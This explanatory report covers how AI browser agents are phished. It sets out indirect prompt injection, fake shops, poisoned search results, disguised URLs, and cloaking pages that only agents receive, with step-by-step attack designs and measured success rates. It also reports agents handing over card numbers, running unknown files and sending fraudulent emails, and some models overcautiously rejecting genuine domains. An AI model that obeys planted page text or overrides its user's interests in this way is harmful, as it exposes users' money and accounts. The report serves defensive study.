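# Phishing aimed at AI agents and websites built to deceive automated browsers

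## How phishing an AI agent differs from phishing a person

Phishing is a fraud in which someone poses as a trusted company or person, usually by email or on a website, to steal passwords, card numbers or other sensitive data. Typically, a message lures the victim to a fake page that collects whatever they type.

Official definitions of phishing assume a human victim. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists eight definitions, and seven of them describe the target as an individual, a user or a subscriber. This assumption holds less well now that people give AI agents tasks to do on the web. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that takes steps, such as opening pages or filling in forms, to carry out a user's request. Security researchers have shown that a page can deceive the agent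 while the user isn't watching, though the user still bears the loss.

A browser agent is an AI agent that controls a web browser. Some are built into the browser, like Comet from the AI search company Perplexity. Others are extensions, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, or run on a server. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise these agents, distinguishes them from crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot, which collect pages in bulk to train models. Unlike a crawler, a browser agent can log in, fill a basket and pay.

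Suppose a user asks a browser agent to buy a black ink cartridge and pay with the card saved in the browser. The agent runs a search and follows a result to a fake shop that imitates a well-known stationery chain. Whoever runs the shop wants the card details.

The case is invented, but *Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes a similar real test. In August 2025 Guardio set up a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked for an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet added the watch to the basket, filled in the saved address and card details without asking, and completed the purchase within seconds. In others it refused, or stopped and left the checkout to the human. Guardio doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, so the test shows only that the failure can happen.

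### What the agent receives from the page

A browser agent works in a loop. It takes in the page, picks an action, carries it out and takes in the page again. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, write the choice of each action as a function:

aₜ = Π(sₜ, T, B, Hₜ)

T is the user's task, and B is background information such as a name, an address or a card number. The term sₜ is what the agent receives of the page at step t, Hₜ is the record of all earlier observations and actions, and Π is the agent together with its language model. The result, aₜ, is an operation (click, type, scroll, navigate), the page element it applies to and, if needed, an argument such as the text to type. The page then changes and the loop repeats. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), the loop ends when the task is complete, the agent can make no further progress or the agent decides to stop.

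The user controls T and B, and the page's owner controls sₜ. Because Hₜ stores earlier observations, words from a page the agent left several steps ago can still affect what it does next.

The form of sₜ, the page representation, varies between agents. The model may receive plain text, the page's HTML, a screenshot, or a structured snapshot, and many agents combine several of these. The snapshot usually comes from the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same wiki front page in three forms. A link that takes many tags in HTML becomes, in the accessibility tree, a number, the word "link", the link's name and a note that it is clickable. Snapshots can be much shorter than HTML. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a weight in kilograms needs more than 100 lines of HTML but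 only a few lines of snapshot. However, a snapshot may leave out which element lies on top of which, or hide interactions that a person would find at once.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes in full what one browser agent sees. At every step the agent receives the user's instruction, its own last action with any error message, the current web address, and a list of the visible, clickable elements, each with a short identifier. The model replies with an identifier and an operation. The software limits the input to 26,000 tokens (fragments of words) and replaces the oldest turns with a short summary when the conversation exceeds that limit. On a long task, the agent may therefore have lost the details of how it reached a shop by the time it pays.

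At the fake stationery shop, an agent of this type receives the request for a cartridge, a note that it has just clicked a search result, an address, and several dozen lines that include a heading with the cartridge's name, a price, a basket button, and links for delivery and returns. A person who opened the same page would see a logo with slightly wrong proportions, product photos in clashing styles, and an extra word in the shop's name in the address bar. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* mentions similar clues on Guardio's fake Walmart site, which had a "wonky logo and URL".

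A text snapshot replaces the logo with its text label, which the fraudster wrote. It also includes the page's address as one line among many, but no step in the agent's loop requires the model to compare that address with the real chain's. A screenshot shows the logo and layout, but if it captures only the rendered page, it leaves out the browser's address bar.

### One stream of text

The task and the page come from parties with opposed interests, yet the model receives both in a single sequence. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes this formally. The input is x = s‖u, where s is the trusted instructions, u is the untrusted content, and ‖ means joined end to end. The same function E converts every token of x into a vector, a list of numbers, and the model works on these vectors. E takes only the token as its input, so the calculation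 does not include whether the token came from s or u.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes how attackers typed database commands into ordinary web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can stop this for good with parameterised queries, under which the database never interprets a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such division between commands and input, because it only predicts the next token. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material that an AI system will read while working for someone else, so that the system follows them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the application.

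Developers usually insert markers that divide the text a model reads into roles, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). The model should treat text in the tool role, which includes web pages, as information and never as instructions. To test how much the markers affect the model, the researchers trained a classifier to read from the internal state of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which role the model assigns to a passage. They then took a short conversation about gardening, removed its markers and marked all of it as user text. The classifier still rated the passages of the model's own reasoning as 85 percent reasoning and 2 percent user text. Style affected the result more than the markers did, and whoever writes a web page controls its style.

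Models can, to some extent, tell instructions from data in the text they receive. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, fed identical malicious text to ten production models by different routes. The models tended to treat the text as data when it appeared in a tool's results, but much more like an instruction when it appeared in the tool's description. Some recent models make this distinction very well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Results vary by model, however. On a more general benchmark that allows the attacker 15 attempts, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a success rate of 2.0 percent against Opus 5 and 20.0 percent against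 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures measure resistance to planted commands, but the cartridge shop doesn't need to plant any. The user has already told the agent to make the purchase, so the page only has to look like the right place to buy.

### Cues, witnesses, authority and scale

The first difference is in the cues that make a site convincing. A person judges a shop largely by its look, so a classic phisher spends effort on logos and layout. If an agent works from text, a clumsy logo doesn't weaken the attack, but the labels, headings and buttons must fit the task. Other cues work on both people and agents. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, sort the inducements they tried on agents into five types drawn from the psychology of persuasion: a trusted name, urgency, the claim that everyone else has already agreed, a reward, and an extra step slipped into a normal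 procedure. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble the manipulation of a customer-service worker more than a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions.

Wu and colleagues also describe what makes the cartridge case hard, using two values for each attack. α is 0 if the page's claims contradict the agent's background information, and 1 if they do not. γ is +1 if the action the attacker wants matches the user's goal, 0 if it only seems to, and −1 if it conflicts with the goal. Entering card details at a checkout matches the goal of buying a cartridge, so γ is +1, and whether the case counts as an attack of their type depends on α. If the agent's background information includes the real chain's address, the fake address contradicts it and α is 0. If the fraudster has invented a brand instead of copying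 one, there may be nothing to contradict. α is then 1, and Wu and colleagues no longer count the case as an attack of their type, because they attribute any remaining risk to the task itself. A careful human shopper would then look for reviews or a company address, but an agent might do so only if its maker or user has asked for it.

Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that web security relies on a human behind each action: browsers open pop-ups only after a click, ask before a site may use the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window. When an agent controls the browser, no person sees these checks. The cartridge buyer gets a message that the order has gone through, and may first learn of the fraud from a card statement.

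Guardio's second test with Comet fell between phishing a person and phishing an agent. The researchers sent an email posing as the bank Wells Fargo from a new address that plainly did not belong to it. Comet marked the email as a to-do item, opened the link and prompted the user to enter the password on the fake login page. The person was still the one deceived, but the agent had treated the page as genuine, and the person never saw the sender's address.

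Someone who recognises a phishing page can protect others by reporting its address to the bank, the imitated company or the browser maker. A person whose agent was phished may never have seen the page, so they have less to report. The cartridge buyer can report a charge, but may not know which site the agent used. The company that runs the agent probably has the best evidence, if it keeps records. David C advises operators to log enough to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output. Automatic blocklists did not make up for the missing reports in Guardio's tests. Google Safe Browsing, the warning service active in Comet, flagged neither the fake Walmart site nor the Wells Fargo page, which was a genuine phishing site that had been online for several days.

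The two victims also differ in what they can do on the attacker's behalf. A phished person typically gives up a secret, which the attacker must then use. A browser agent often works inside accounts where the user has already logged in; Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* describes it as browsing "as us". Iqbal calls this a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that holds someone's authority and misuses it at the prompting of a party that has none. Text on a page cannot send a request to a server, but an agent persuaded by that text can send one with the user's authority.

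A demonstration by the blogger zansara in February 2026 shows how little an attacker may need to ask for. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, held a secret key to an imaginary online service, and had one tool, for fetching web pages. It refused when someone asked for the key. But when someone asked for a working example of a call to the service, it looked up the documentation, found a counterfeit version that pointed to a test server the attacker controlled, and tried out its example there with the real key. The request corresponds to the lure in ordinary phishing, the false documentation to the fake login page, and the test server to the place that captures the secret. The agent had followed its instruction not to tell anyone the key. In the cartridge case, the user has authorised one purchase, but the agent may also have access to an open mailbox and a stored home address.

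The two kinds of phishing differ most in scale. A classic phisher sends the same message to many people, who differ in mood, knowledge and attention, and relies on the few who fall for it. Users of an AI browser all share the same agent, so a page that works on one user's browser may work on everyone's. Wu and colleagues warn that a single crafted page could cause thousands of identical unsafe operations. The attacker can also test the page privately on a copy of the same product, without alerting any victims. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that Guardio had refined a scam page against Comet in this way until it worked.

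A page that deceives an agent once may not deceive it every time. Comet's behaviour on the fake Walmart site varied from run to run, and different users arrive with different tasks. Because users share the same agent, its maker can also correct a weakness for all of them at once, which nobody can do for human shoppers.

### Three techniques, often in one attack

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, uses the term "agent traps" for web content built to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and describes many kinds. Three techniques matter most for a case like the cartridge shop.

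The shop's server can use technical traces to estimate whether a visitor is a person or an agent, then send people a harmless site and agents the fraudulent one. This is called cloaking, and it deceives anyone who inspects the site, including a buyer who goes back to see what happened.

The page can also contain hidden instructions, in text that is invisible or too small or faint for a person to read but still enters the agent's representation of the page. In the cartridge case, such text could direct the agent to enter details that no purchase requires. This is indirect prompt injection, and it also works on honest sites where strangers can post. An attacker can use a review or an advertisement on a real shop's site because, as Iqbal notes, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text in the agent's representation.

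A page can also deceive an agent with just a false name, a plausible product and an ordinary checkout, and contain no command for a filter to find. OpenAI concedes that spotting such material amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Defences that trace who wrote each part of a page do not help much either. Iqbal's design, which does this, assumes the site is honest, so it does not cover attackers who control the site, such as the owner of the cartridge shop.

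An attacker can use all three at once, with a fake checkout that only agents receive and a hidden line that hurries them through it. The boundary between the second and the third is not sharp. Guo and colleagues copy web pages and add a pop-up claiming that the visitor must log in to continue, which they call phishing-style indirect prompt injection. Wu and colleagues test fake verification pop-ups and say these involve no prompt injection. One workable test is whether the text gives the agent an order or makes a false claim about the situation and lets the agent draw the conclusion, though "You must log in to continue" does a bit of both.

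### Machine-targeted content that is not phishing

Hidden text for machines does not prove fraud. Machine-targeted content is anything on a website meant to be read by automated systems and not by human visitors. Much of it is routine, such as the robots.txt file, which lists rules on which pages crawlers may visit, or the sitemap, which lists the site's pages for search engines.

Even text that tries to command AI systems mostly has aims other than phishing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined injected instructions on public websites and found many that tell a visiting AI to output random numbers, apparently to spoil the data that scrapers collect. Others forbid the reuse of personal details or copyrighted work, or try to expose bots by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Some are less innocent and tell the AI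 to praise a product or recommend a job candidate. Only 13 of 15,387 instances tried to extract secrets. The instructions usually targeted crawlers and scrapers, which normally have no access to a user's credit card.

Phishing an agent also does not require content written for machines. Guardio's fake Walmart had a design and checkout convincing enough to fool human shoppers, and Comet bought from it. The cartridge shop could likewise be a page built for people years ago that an agent now visits on someone's behalf.

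## How agents are led to hostile pages

The fake stationery shop makes no money until an agent opens it. Guardio's Walmart test skipped this step because the researchers opened the fake shop in Comet themselves. A real fraudster has to put the address where an agent will find it, and the agent has to choose it over others. Agents get addresses from search engines, from links on other pages and in messages, and from the language model's memory.

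### Search results

SEO poisoning manipulates search rankings so that a hostile page appears among the top results. Criminals used it against people long before agents existed. An agent receives a title, an address and a short summary of each result as text, sometimes with the text of the page. It may then search again, and it bases its choice on everything it has read.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted search results change what an agent recommends. They stored real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then replaced up to three of the ten results with invented ones promoting a particular brand. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended that brand in its final answer. Success rates across 13 models ranged from 0.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent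 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Hidden instructions to the agent almost never worked (0.3 percent on average). One forged institutional source worked in 14.2 percent of cases, and three seemingly independent sources that agreed worked in 24.8 percent. The most effective version, at 37.2 percent, combined a fake authority, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 39 percent with one supporting source to 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Neither repeating a single source nor changing its position in the list made a difference. The cartridge fraudster would probably gain more from a fake review and a fake forum thread than from moving the shop up the first page of results.

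Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted planted sources but also distrusted real software. When the researchers asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source agent, without planting anything, it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten questions sensibly, but recommended an invented add-on in all ten once the researchers planted three agreeing sources.

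These tests assume that the planted pages already rank in the top ten, which a real attacker would have to achieve. Agents that search repeatedly are also harder to mislead with one page than an agent that may search only once, such as one buying an ink cartridge. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a review of agents that write long research reports, cross-checking often weakens the effect of a single planted page, but attacks succeed much more often if the attacker can add an entry to the results of every query.

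Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, tested seven live AI search products in late 2024. For each of 100 known malicious sites, they searched for keywords drawn from the site. Grok cited a malicious site without any warning in 41 of the 100 searches, and ChatGPT Search did so in 12. When the researchers rephrased the keywords as ordinary questions, the counts were 44 and 5. Most people's searches are safer, because these keywords came from the malicious sites themselves.

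In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues built a website about an invented subject and, about three weeks later, a copy. They added "Official Website" to the copy's title and a warning to readers not to trust the original. They did no search optimisation. They ran Perplexity with eight different models, and with every one it identified the copy as the authentic site and attached warnings to the original. Because the subject was invented, the models had little information beyond the two sites' own claims. A small new shop might also lack the years of news and reviews that point to a well-known chain's real address.

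### Suggested login pages and phone numbers

A chatbot can also supply a wrong address with no attacker involved. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, Netcraft, which sells phishing detection and takedown, reports asking models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The models gave 97 different domains (website names), of which the brands owned 64. Another 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. A fraudster could register one of the unclaimed names and wait for chatbots to send visitors.

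*Phishing Scams Can Deceive Large Language Models* (Alger, July 2025) reported that more than one in three people were sent to the wrong site, but Netcraft's figures do not show this because they count distinct domains, not answers. A model that gave the right address 99 times and a wrong one once would add one right domain and one wrong domain to the count. Netcraft also found a live case in which Perplexity, asked for the Wells Fargo login page, listed a fake page on Google's free website service first, above the real bank's site.

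AI assistants also give out wrong support phone numbers. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, an undated test by a marketing agency, found that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave a number in 97 to 99 percent of cases, whether or not it was correct. Most wrong numbers aren't scams, but some are. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records cases in which people called fraudulent support lines shown in Google's AI summaries and lost money.

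In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described a campaign to plant fake airline support numbers online. The scammers put them on hacked government and university sites, popular blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews, so that AI assistants would repeat them as official. Gizmodo named Perplexity and Google AI Overviews among the affected services.

### Links on trusted platforms

The scammers in Aurascape's account relied on the reputation of the sites where they planted their numbers. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study from Columbia University and the University of Maryland, tested a similar approach on browser agents. The researchers invented a product, an "AI-Enhanced German Refrigerator", and built a shop for it with its own domain, detailed specifications, a privacy notice and a credit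 card form. They chose an obscure product so that their posts would turn up in searches without getting in the way of real users. They had Google index the shop and advertised it on the discussion site Reddit.

The attack has four steps:

1. The user gives the agent a shopping task, and the agent looks for information on Google or Reddit.
2. The agent opens one of the attacker's posts, which tells it to go to the shop's site and complete the user's request there.
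3. The agent follows the link.
4. Text on the shop's site tells the agent to fill in the form to receive the product's full specifications.

Li and colleagues tested this attack on two commercial agents, MultiOn and Anthropic's Computer Use. It worked on MultiOn in early tests, but MultiOn went offline before they could count results, so the figures come from Computer Use alone. They had stored an address and card details in its system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. When the agent started from the Reddit post, it gave away the card details in all 10 trials. When the researchers gave it the shop's URL directly, the attack failed in all 10.

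The researchers conclude that agents trust established platforms. That may be right, but the Reddit post also differed from the bare link by including an instruction to visit the shop and finish the task there. Placing the same instruction on an unknown site would have separated its effect from the platform's. The most effective posts were also the simplest, with no images and hardly any reason to visit the shop.

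The 10 out of 10 rate also doesn't measure how often an agent would find the post on its own, because the counted trials began at the post. Li and colleagues chose not to flood busy forums to measure this. By the same route, they got Computer Use to download and run an unknown file in 10 of 10 trials, and to send fraudulent emails from the user's account in another 10 of 10. Anthropic had launched Computer Use only in October 2024. Its newer models resist planted instructions far better, as the Opus 5 results show, so these figures describe the agents of early 2025.

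### Disguised addresses

An agent can read a link's address before following it. The owner of shop.stationer.example/ink?colour=black had to register only stationer.example, and can choose almost any words for the subdomain (shop), the path (ink) and the parameter (colour=black). A fraudster can fill those parts with reassuring words, or register a name one letter away from a famous one.

Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested 11 kinds of deceptive web address. One AI agent recommended the address and another decided whether to accept it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model, the second agent accepted misspelt versions of well-known names in about 86 percent of trials, averaged over runs with and without added defences. It accepted only 17.5 percent when a real brand's domain appeared as a subdomain of the attacker's. The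 researchers ran each combination just 10 times, and the results depended heavily on the software around the model. When a Cyrillic letter replaced an identical-looking Latin one, GPT-4o-mini with no added defences accepted the address in 0, 40 or 100 percent of trials, depending on which of three agent frameworks it ran in.

Reassuring wording sometimes made an attack fail. The attack failed in every test when the recommendation called the site "secure", but succeeded in every test once the researchers removed that word. They guess that the word makes the model check for danger.

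In January 2026 a partly overlapping team published *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test with 61,845 disguised addresses. The team took domains from public lists of malicious sites in seven categories: phishing, malware, fraud, hacked sites, information theft, remote control and malicious advertising. They kept each domain unchanged and wrote the subdomain, path or parameter to suit one of ten everyday scenarios, such as parcel tracking, online shopping or job search. Each of 12 models received a short message recommending an address, with instructions to assess the risk. Where a model accepted 10 percent or fewer of the addresses in a scenario, the researchers used another model to rewrite those addresses in up to ten rounds. This is an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises repeatedly based on how the target responds.

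The table shows the share of addresses each model accepted, averaged over the ten scenarios. A dash means the researchers skipped the rewriting because the model had already accepted enough addresses.

| Model | Original addresses (%) | After rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99.9 | – |
| Mistral Small | 98.2 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.9 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-Chat (V3.1) | 84.5 | – |
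| Mistral 7B | 51.1 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 34.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen-Plus | 30.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.1 | 32.9 |

These models, all now old, accepted 82.9 percent of addresses that offered a weather report. They accepted a smaller share for food delivery and parcel tracking, which involve money or personal details.

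Reassuring phrases misled the models more often (71.5 percent) than a well-known site's domain placed inside the address (60.9 percent). Subdomains of up to 20 characters misled them more often than longer ones, while the length of the path or parameter made no difference. Addresses with newer endings such as .link and .art misled them more often than those ending in .com or .net. The researchers suppose that models regard familiar endings as more normal, which doesn't fit this last result.

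The test measures trust in the message as well as in the address, because the message often presents the link as genuine, as in the parcel scenario, where it calls the link "the official tracking page". The disguise still seems to make attacks more successful. In a small comparison with Llama 3 8B, two undisguised attacks succeeded in 15 and 20 percent of trials, and two disguised ones in 60 and 75 percent.

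The team trained a small model, URLGuard, based on Llama 2 7B, to screen addresses before the agent opens them. They used only 280 labelled examples, half malicious and half normal, and all the malicious ones were based on the shopping scenario. In the other nine scenarios, average acceptance of malicious addresses fell from about 98 percent to 17 percent, though it remained high for music (61 percent) and weather (70 percent). A filter that rejected every address containing a sentence would also do well on this benchmark. Kong, Wu and colleagues give no false alarm rate, so URLGuard may also block many honest addresses.

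### Comparing addresses letter by letter

An agent's language model can miss a lookalike domain because other words in the input can change its answer. An ordinary program that compares a shop's domain with the real one will find any difference, even between a Latin "o" and a Cyrillic one, because computers store them as different characters. Agents that use such a program should have an advantage over people, who skim addresses and can't see the difference between the two letters.

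Chiba, Nakano and Koide came close to testing this directly in *ClaimMirage* (September 2026). They asked five models whether various domain names deserved a security alert. Each name contained a misspelt brand, the words "developer-test" and either a safety claim such as "not-phishing" or a control phrase of the same length such as "not-archived". In one setting, the prompt also gave the brand's real domain. In that setting, Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert for 90.2 percent of the names with control phrases but only 44.8 percent of those with safety claims, even though the safety claims did not make the domains match. Gemma 3 27B, given the same prompt, flagged every name.

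Claims of approval such as "official" often increased alerts instead of reducing them. When Llama did not have the real domain for comparison, these claims raised its alert rate from 32.3 to 98.0 percent.

Newer models make a different mistake, which is to reject genuine domains. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash whether particular domains belonged to 36 heavily phished brands. Without tools, the models seldom accepted a domain the brand didn't own (about 0.5 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash). But the four models also rejected between 74 and 92 percent of the brands' genuine domains. Some of these look suspicious because companies register lookalikes of their own names to keep them from fraudsters. Still, a shopping agent this cautious would avoid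 many real shops.

Access to WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain, cut wrong rejections to between 20 and 33 percent. Part of this gain comes from the design of the test, because Mashood and Nabeel had also used registration records to decide which domains were genuine. Web search alone did not reliably help.

These studies show that models don't reliably use a computer's ability to compare addresses exactly, but they tested only models, so they can't show whether a person would have done better on the same addresses. Developers can leave the comparison to ordinary software, but the software needs a genuine address to compare with. The refrigerator shop imitated no one, so an exact comparison would have found nothing wrong with it. The user who wanted an ink cartridge never named a shop, so the agent would have to notice which chain's name the page uses, then look up that chain's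 address somewhere the fraudster doesn't control.

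## Showing AI agents a different page from the one people see

Cloaking, a technique older than AI agents, means showing different visitors different pages at the same address. It is possible because a web server answers each request separately. The owner of a fake stationery shop could show agents a checkout and people a page about recycling printer parts, so an agent that has checked the shop's address still doesn't know whether other visitors see the same shop.

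### From search spam to AI agents

Spammers first used cloaking on search engines. Every browser and crawler sends websites a user-agent string, a short text that identifies it. A spammer's server could look for a name such as Googlebot in that string, return a page written to rank well, and show a different page to people who clicked the search result. Zychlinski (2025) describes other versions in *A Whole New World*, in which the server checks the visitor's network address against a list or exploits the fact that some crawlers don't run JavaScript. Lane (2026) writes in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* that Google spent twenty years teaching site owners that cloaking gets their sites removed from its results.

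Phishers use cloaking the other way round. Their servers send a harmless page to search crawlers and security scanners and save the fake login page for people, so the site stays online longer. In the attack that Zychlinski described in September 2025, people get the harmless page too, and only agents get the hostile one. It has three steps:

1. The agent requests a page.
2. The server, often with the help of a script in the page, estimates whether the visitor is a person, a known crawler or an agent.
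3. If the evidence points strongly to an agent, the server returns the hostile page. Otherwise it returns the harmless one.

The hostile page may look identical to the harmless one and differ only in its hidden instructions, or it may be a different page. It can also include an instruction for the agent to finish the user's original task afterwards, so the user gets a plausible result and has no reason to investigate.

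If the server mistakes an agent for a person, the attacker loses one victim. Mistaking a person for an agent is worse for the attacker, because that person sees the fraud and may report it. In Zychlinski's design, the server sends the harmless page to any visitor it can't identify. An attacker who follows this rule could still profit while missing most agents. Web archives won't contain the hostile page if their crawlers never received it.

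### What gives an agent away

Fingerprinting means identifying the kind of visitor from technical and behavioural traces. Some traces arrive with the first request, while others appear only once the visitor starts using the page.

The user-agent string is the easiest signal for a website to read. OpenAI publishes the names of its bots, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT to read it. But software can send any name, and agents that control Chromium (the open-source base of Google Chrome) often send the same string as a human user's browser.

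Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, measured how far the names crawlers give themselves can be trusted. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each distinct visitor its own version of the details. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, in March and April 2026, they began asking 22 chatbots about the sites and checked which versions they repeated. Eighteen chatbots repeated details from the sites. Six of them, including xAI's Grok and Moonshot's Kimi, repeated text that the server had sent only to visitors calling themselves ordinary browsers. Kimi seemed to rotate through a long list of browser names.

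Ten of the 18 chatbots repeated text that the server had sent to a search engine's crawler. Anthropic's Claude, for example, returned what the Brave search engine's crawler had received. A hostile server that looked only for the names of AI companies' bots would therefore miss some AI products. If it also sent search crawlers the harmless page, as Zychlinski proposes, chatbots that rely on a search index would repeat the harmless version. However, a chatbot that has received a false page can keep repeating it after the site goes offline. When the researchers took half of their sites offline and closed the other half to crawlers, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept repeating details from both groups.

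The visitor's network address is harder to disguise, because it shows which company's network the request came from. ChatGPT Agent and Manus, a browser agent owned by Meta, run on remote servers, so their requests come from data centres, which few people browse from. Comet, Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's browser Atlas run on the user's computer and share their home connection.

Scripts in the page can read the browser's properties, such as the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. *FP-Agent*, a May 2026 study from the University of California, Davis, found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a single font, whether it claimed to be a Linux machine or a Mac. Manus reported no fonts at all. Atlas, Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use reported the properties of the computer they ran on, so all three looked alike on the same Mac.

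Automation software also leaves traces. Many agents control the browser through libraries such as Playwright, and some of these libraries turn on a browser property that marks the browser as automated. An agent's requests can also contain inconsistencies. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that 89 percent of Browser Use's requests combined headers (the lines of information sent with a request) in ways that no real browser does. AutoGen, another open-source agent, usually identified itself as Microsoft Edge in one header and as a version of Chrome that runs without a window in another.

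Lane found a similar check on a live site in August 2026 when he requested pages from the magazine Time with a command-line tool called curl. The server sent the page when curl identified itself as Chrome but refused the request when curl identified itself as OpenAI's GPTBot. A different program that also identified itself as GPTBot got through. After ruling out the headers, Lane concluded that the server was examining the handshake that sets up the encrypted connection, which differs between programs regardless of the name they send.

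The last group of signals comes from how the visitor uses the page. A person's mouse leaves a continuous trail, but the pointers of all seven agents in *FP-Agent* jumped to where they clicked. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into forms. Manus typed, but averaged 1.39 milliseconds between keys. People also varied their typing rhythm far more than any agent, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. These habits depend on the product and its version. Kang and colleagues recorded some mouse movement and dozens of key presses from the agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

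### How accurately researchers identified agents

Both studies built their own websites, recorded visits from agents and people, and trained software to tell the visitors apart.

*FP-Agent* covered Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern, which is also open-source. Each agent made 1,000 visits, in which it booked a flight, shopped or posted in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, making 546 visits in total. The researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the visits and tested it on the rest.

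Kang and colleagues recorded 30 visits from each of six agents. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The other three were built by the makers of the models they ran on, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Thirty people and three conventional crawlers visited the same site. Its pages contained small puzzles. One was a button that appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it.

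The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A classifier scores 1 only if it finds every case and makes no false identifications.

| Signals used | *FP-Agent* | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.82 | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 0.85 |
| Encrypted connection | – | 0.74 |
| Request headers | – | 0.79 |
| Mouse, typing and scrolling | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| All combined | 1.00 | 1.00 |

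The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Each classifier had to choose only among visitors it had been trained on, and in *FP-Agent* the test visits came from the same tasks and the same few machines as the training visits. When the Davis researchers tested the classifier on a new task, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, but was still 0.93 to 0.97 using all signals combined. The participants in Kang and colleagues' study all used one laptop belonging to the researchers, so the classifier largely learned to recognise that machine's connection as "human".

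A hostile server that sends the same page to every agent has an easier task than these classifiers, which had to name the particular agent. Most of their difficulty was in telling agents apart. Using connection data or headers alone, Kang and colleagues' classifier never identified Gemini correctly, because its traffic looked almost the same as that of Claude and ChatGPT. With the same data, it identified people with scores of 0.97 and 0.95, and it still scored 0.84 and 0.94 after the researchers removed features that might reveal the particular computer or network.

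Time is a bigger obstacle for the attacker, because the server has to choose a page before it has seen much of the visitor. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' combined classifier scored just over 0.6. In *FP-Agent*, the combined score levelled off after about a minute of activity, and the score from behaviour alone levelled off after about three minutes. Kang and colleagues suggest that honest sites identify agents on a page with nothing sensitive on it, placed before their content. A hostile site could do the same. In a shop, it could use the pages that buyers usually pass through before the checkout.

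Most websites are worse at detecting AI agents than the researchers were. The Davis team turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and sent all seven agents to the site. Only Manus failed to complete its tasks, probably because it identifies itself. Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the agents running on the researchers' own computers continued their tasks.

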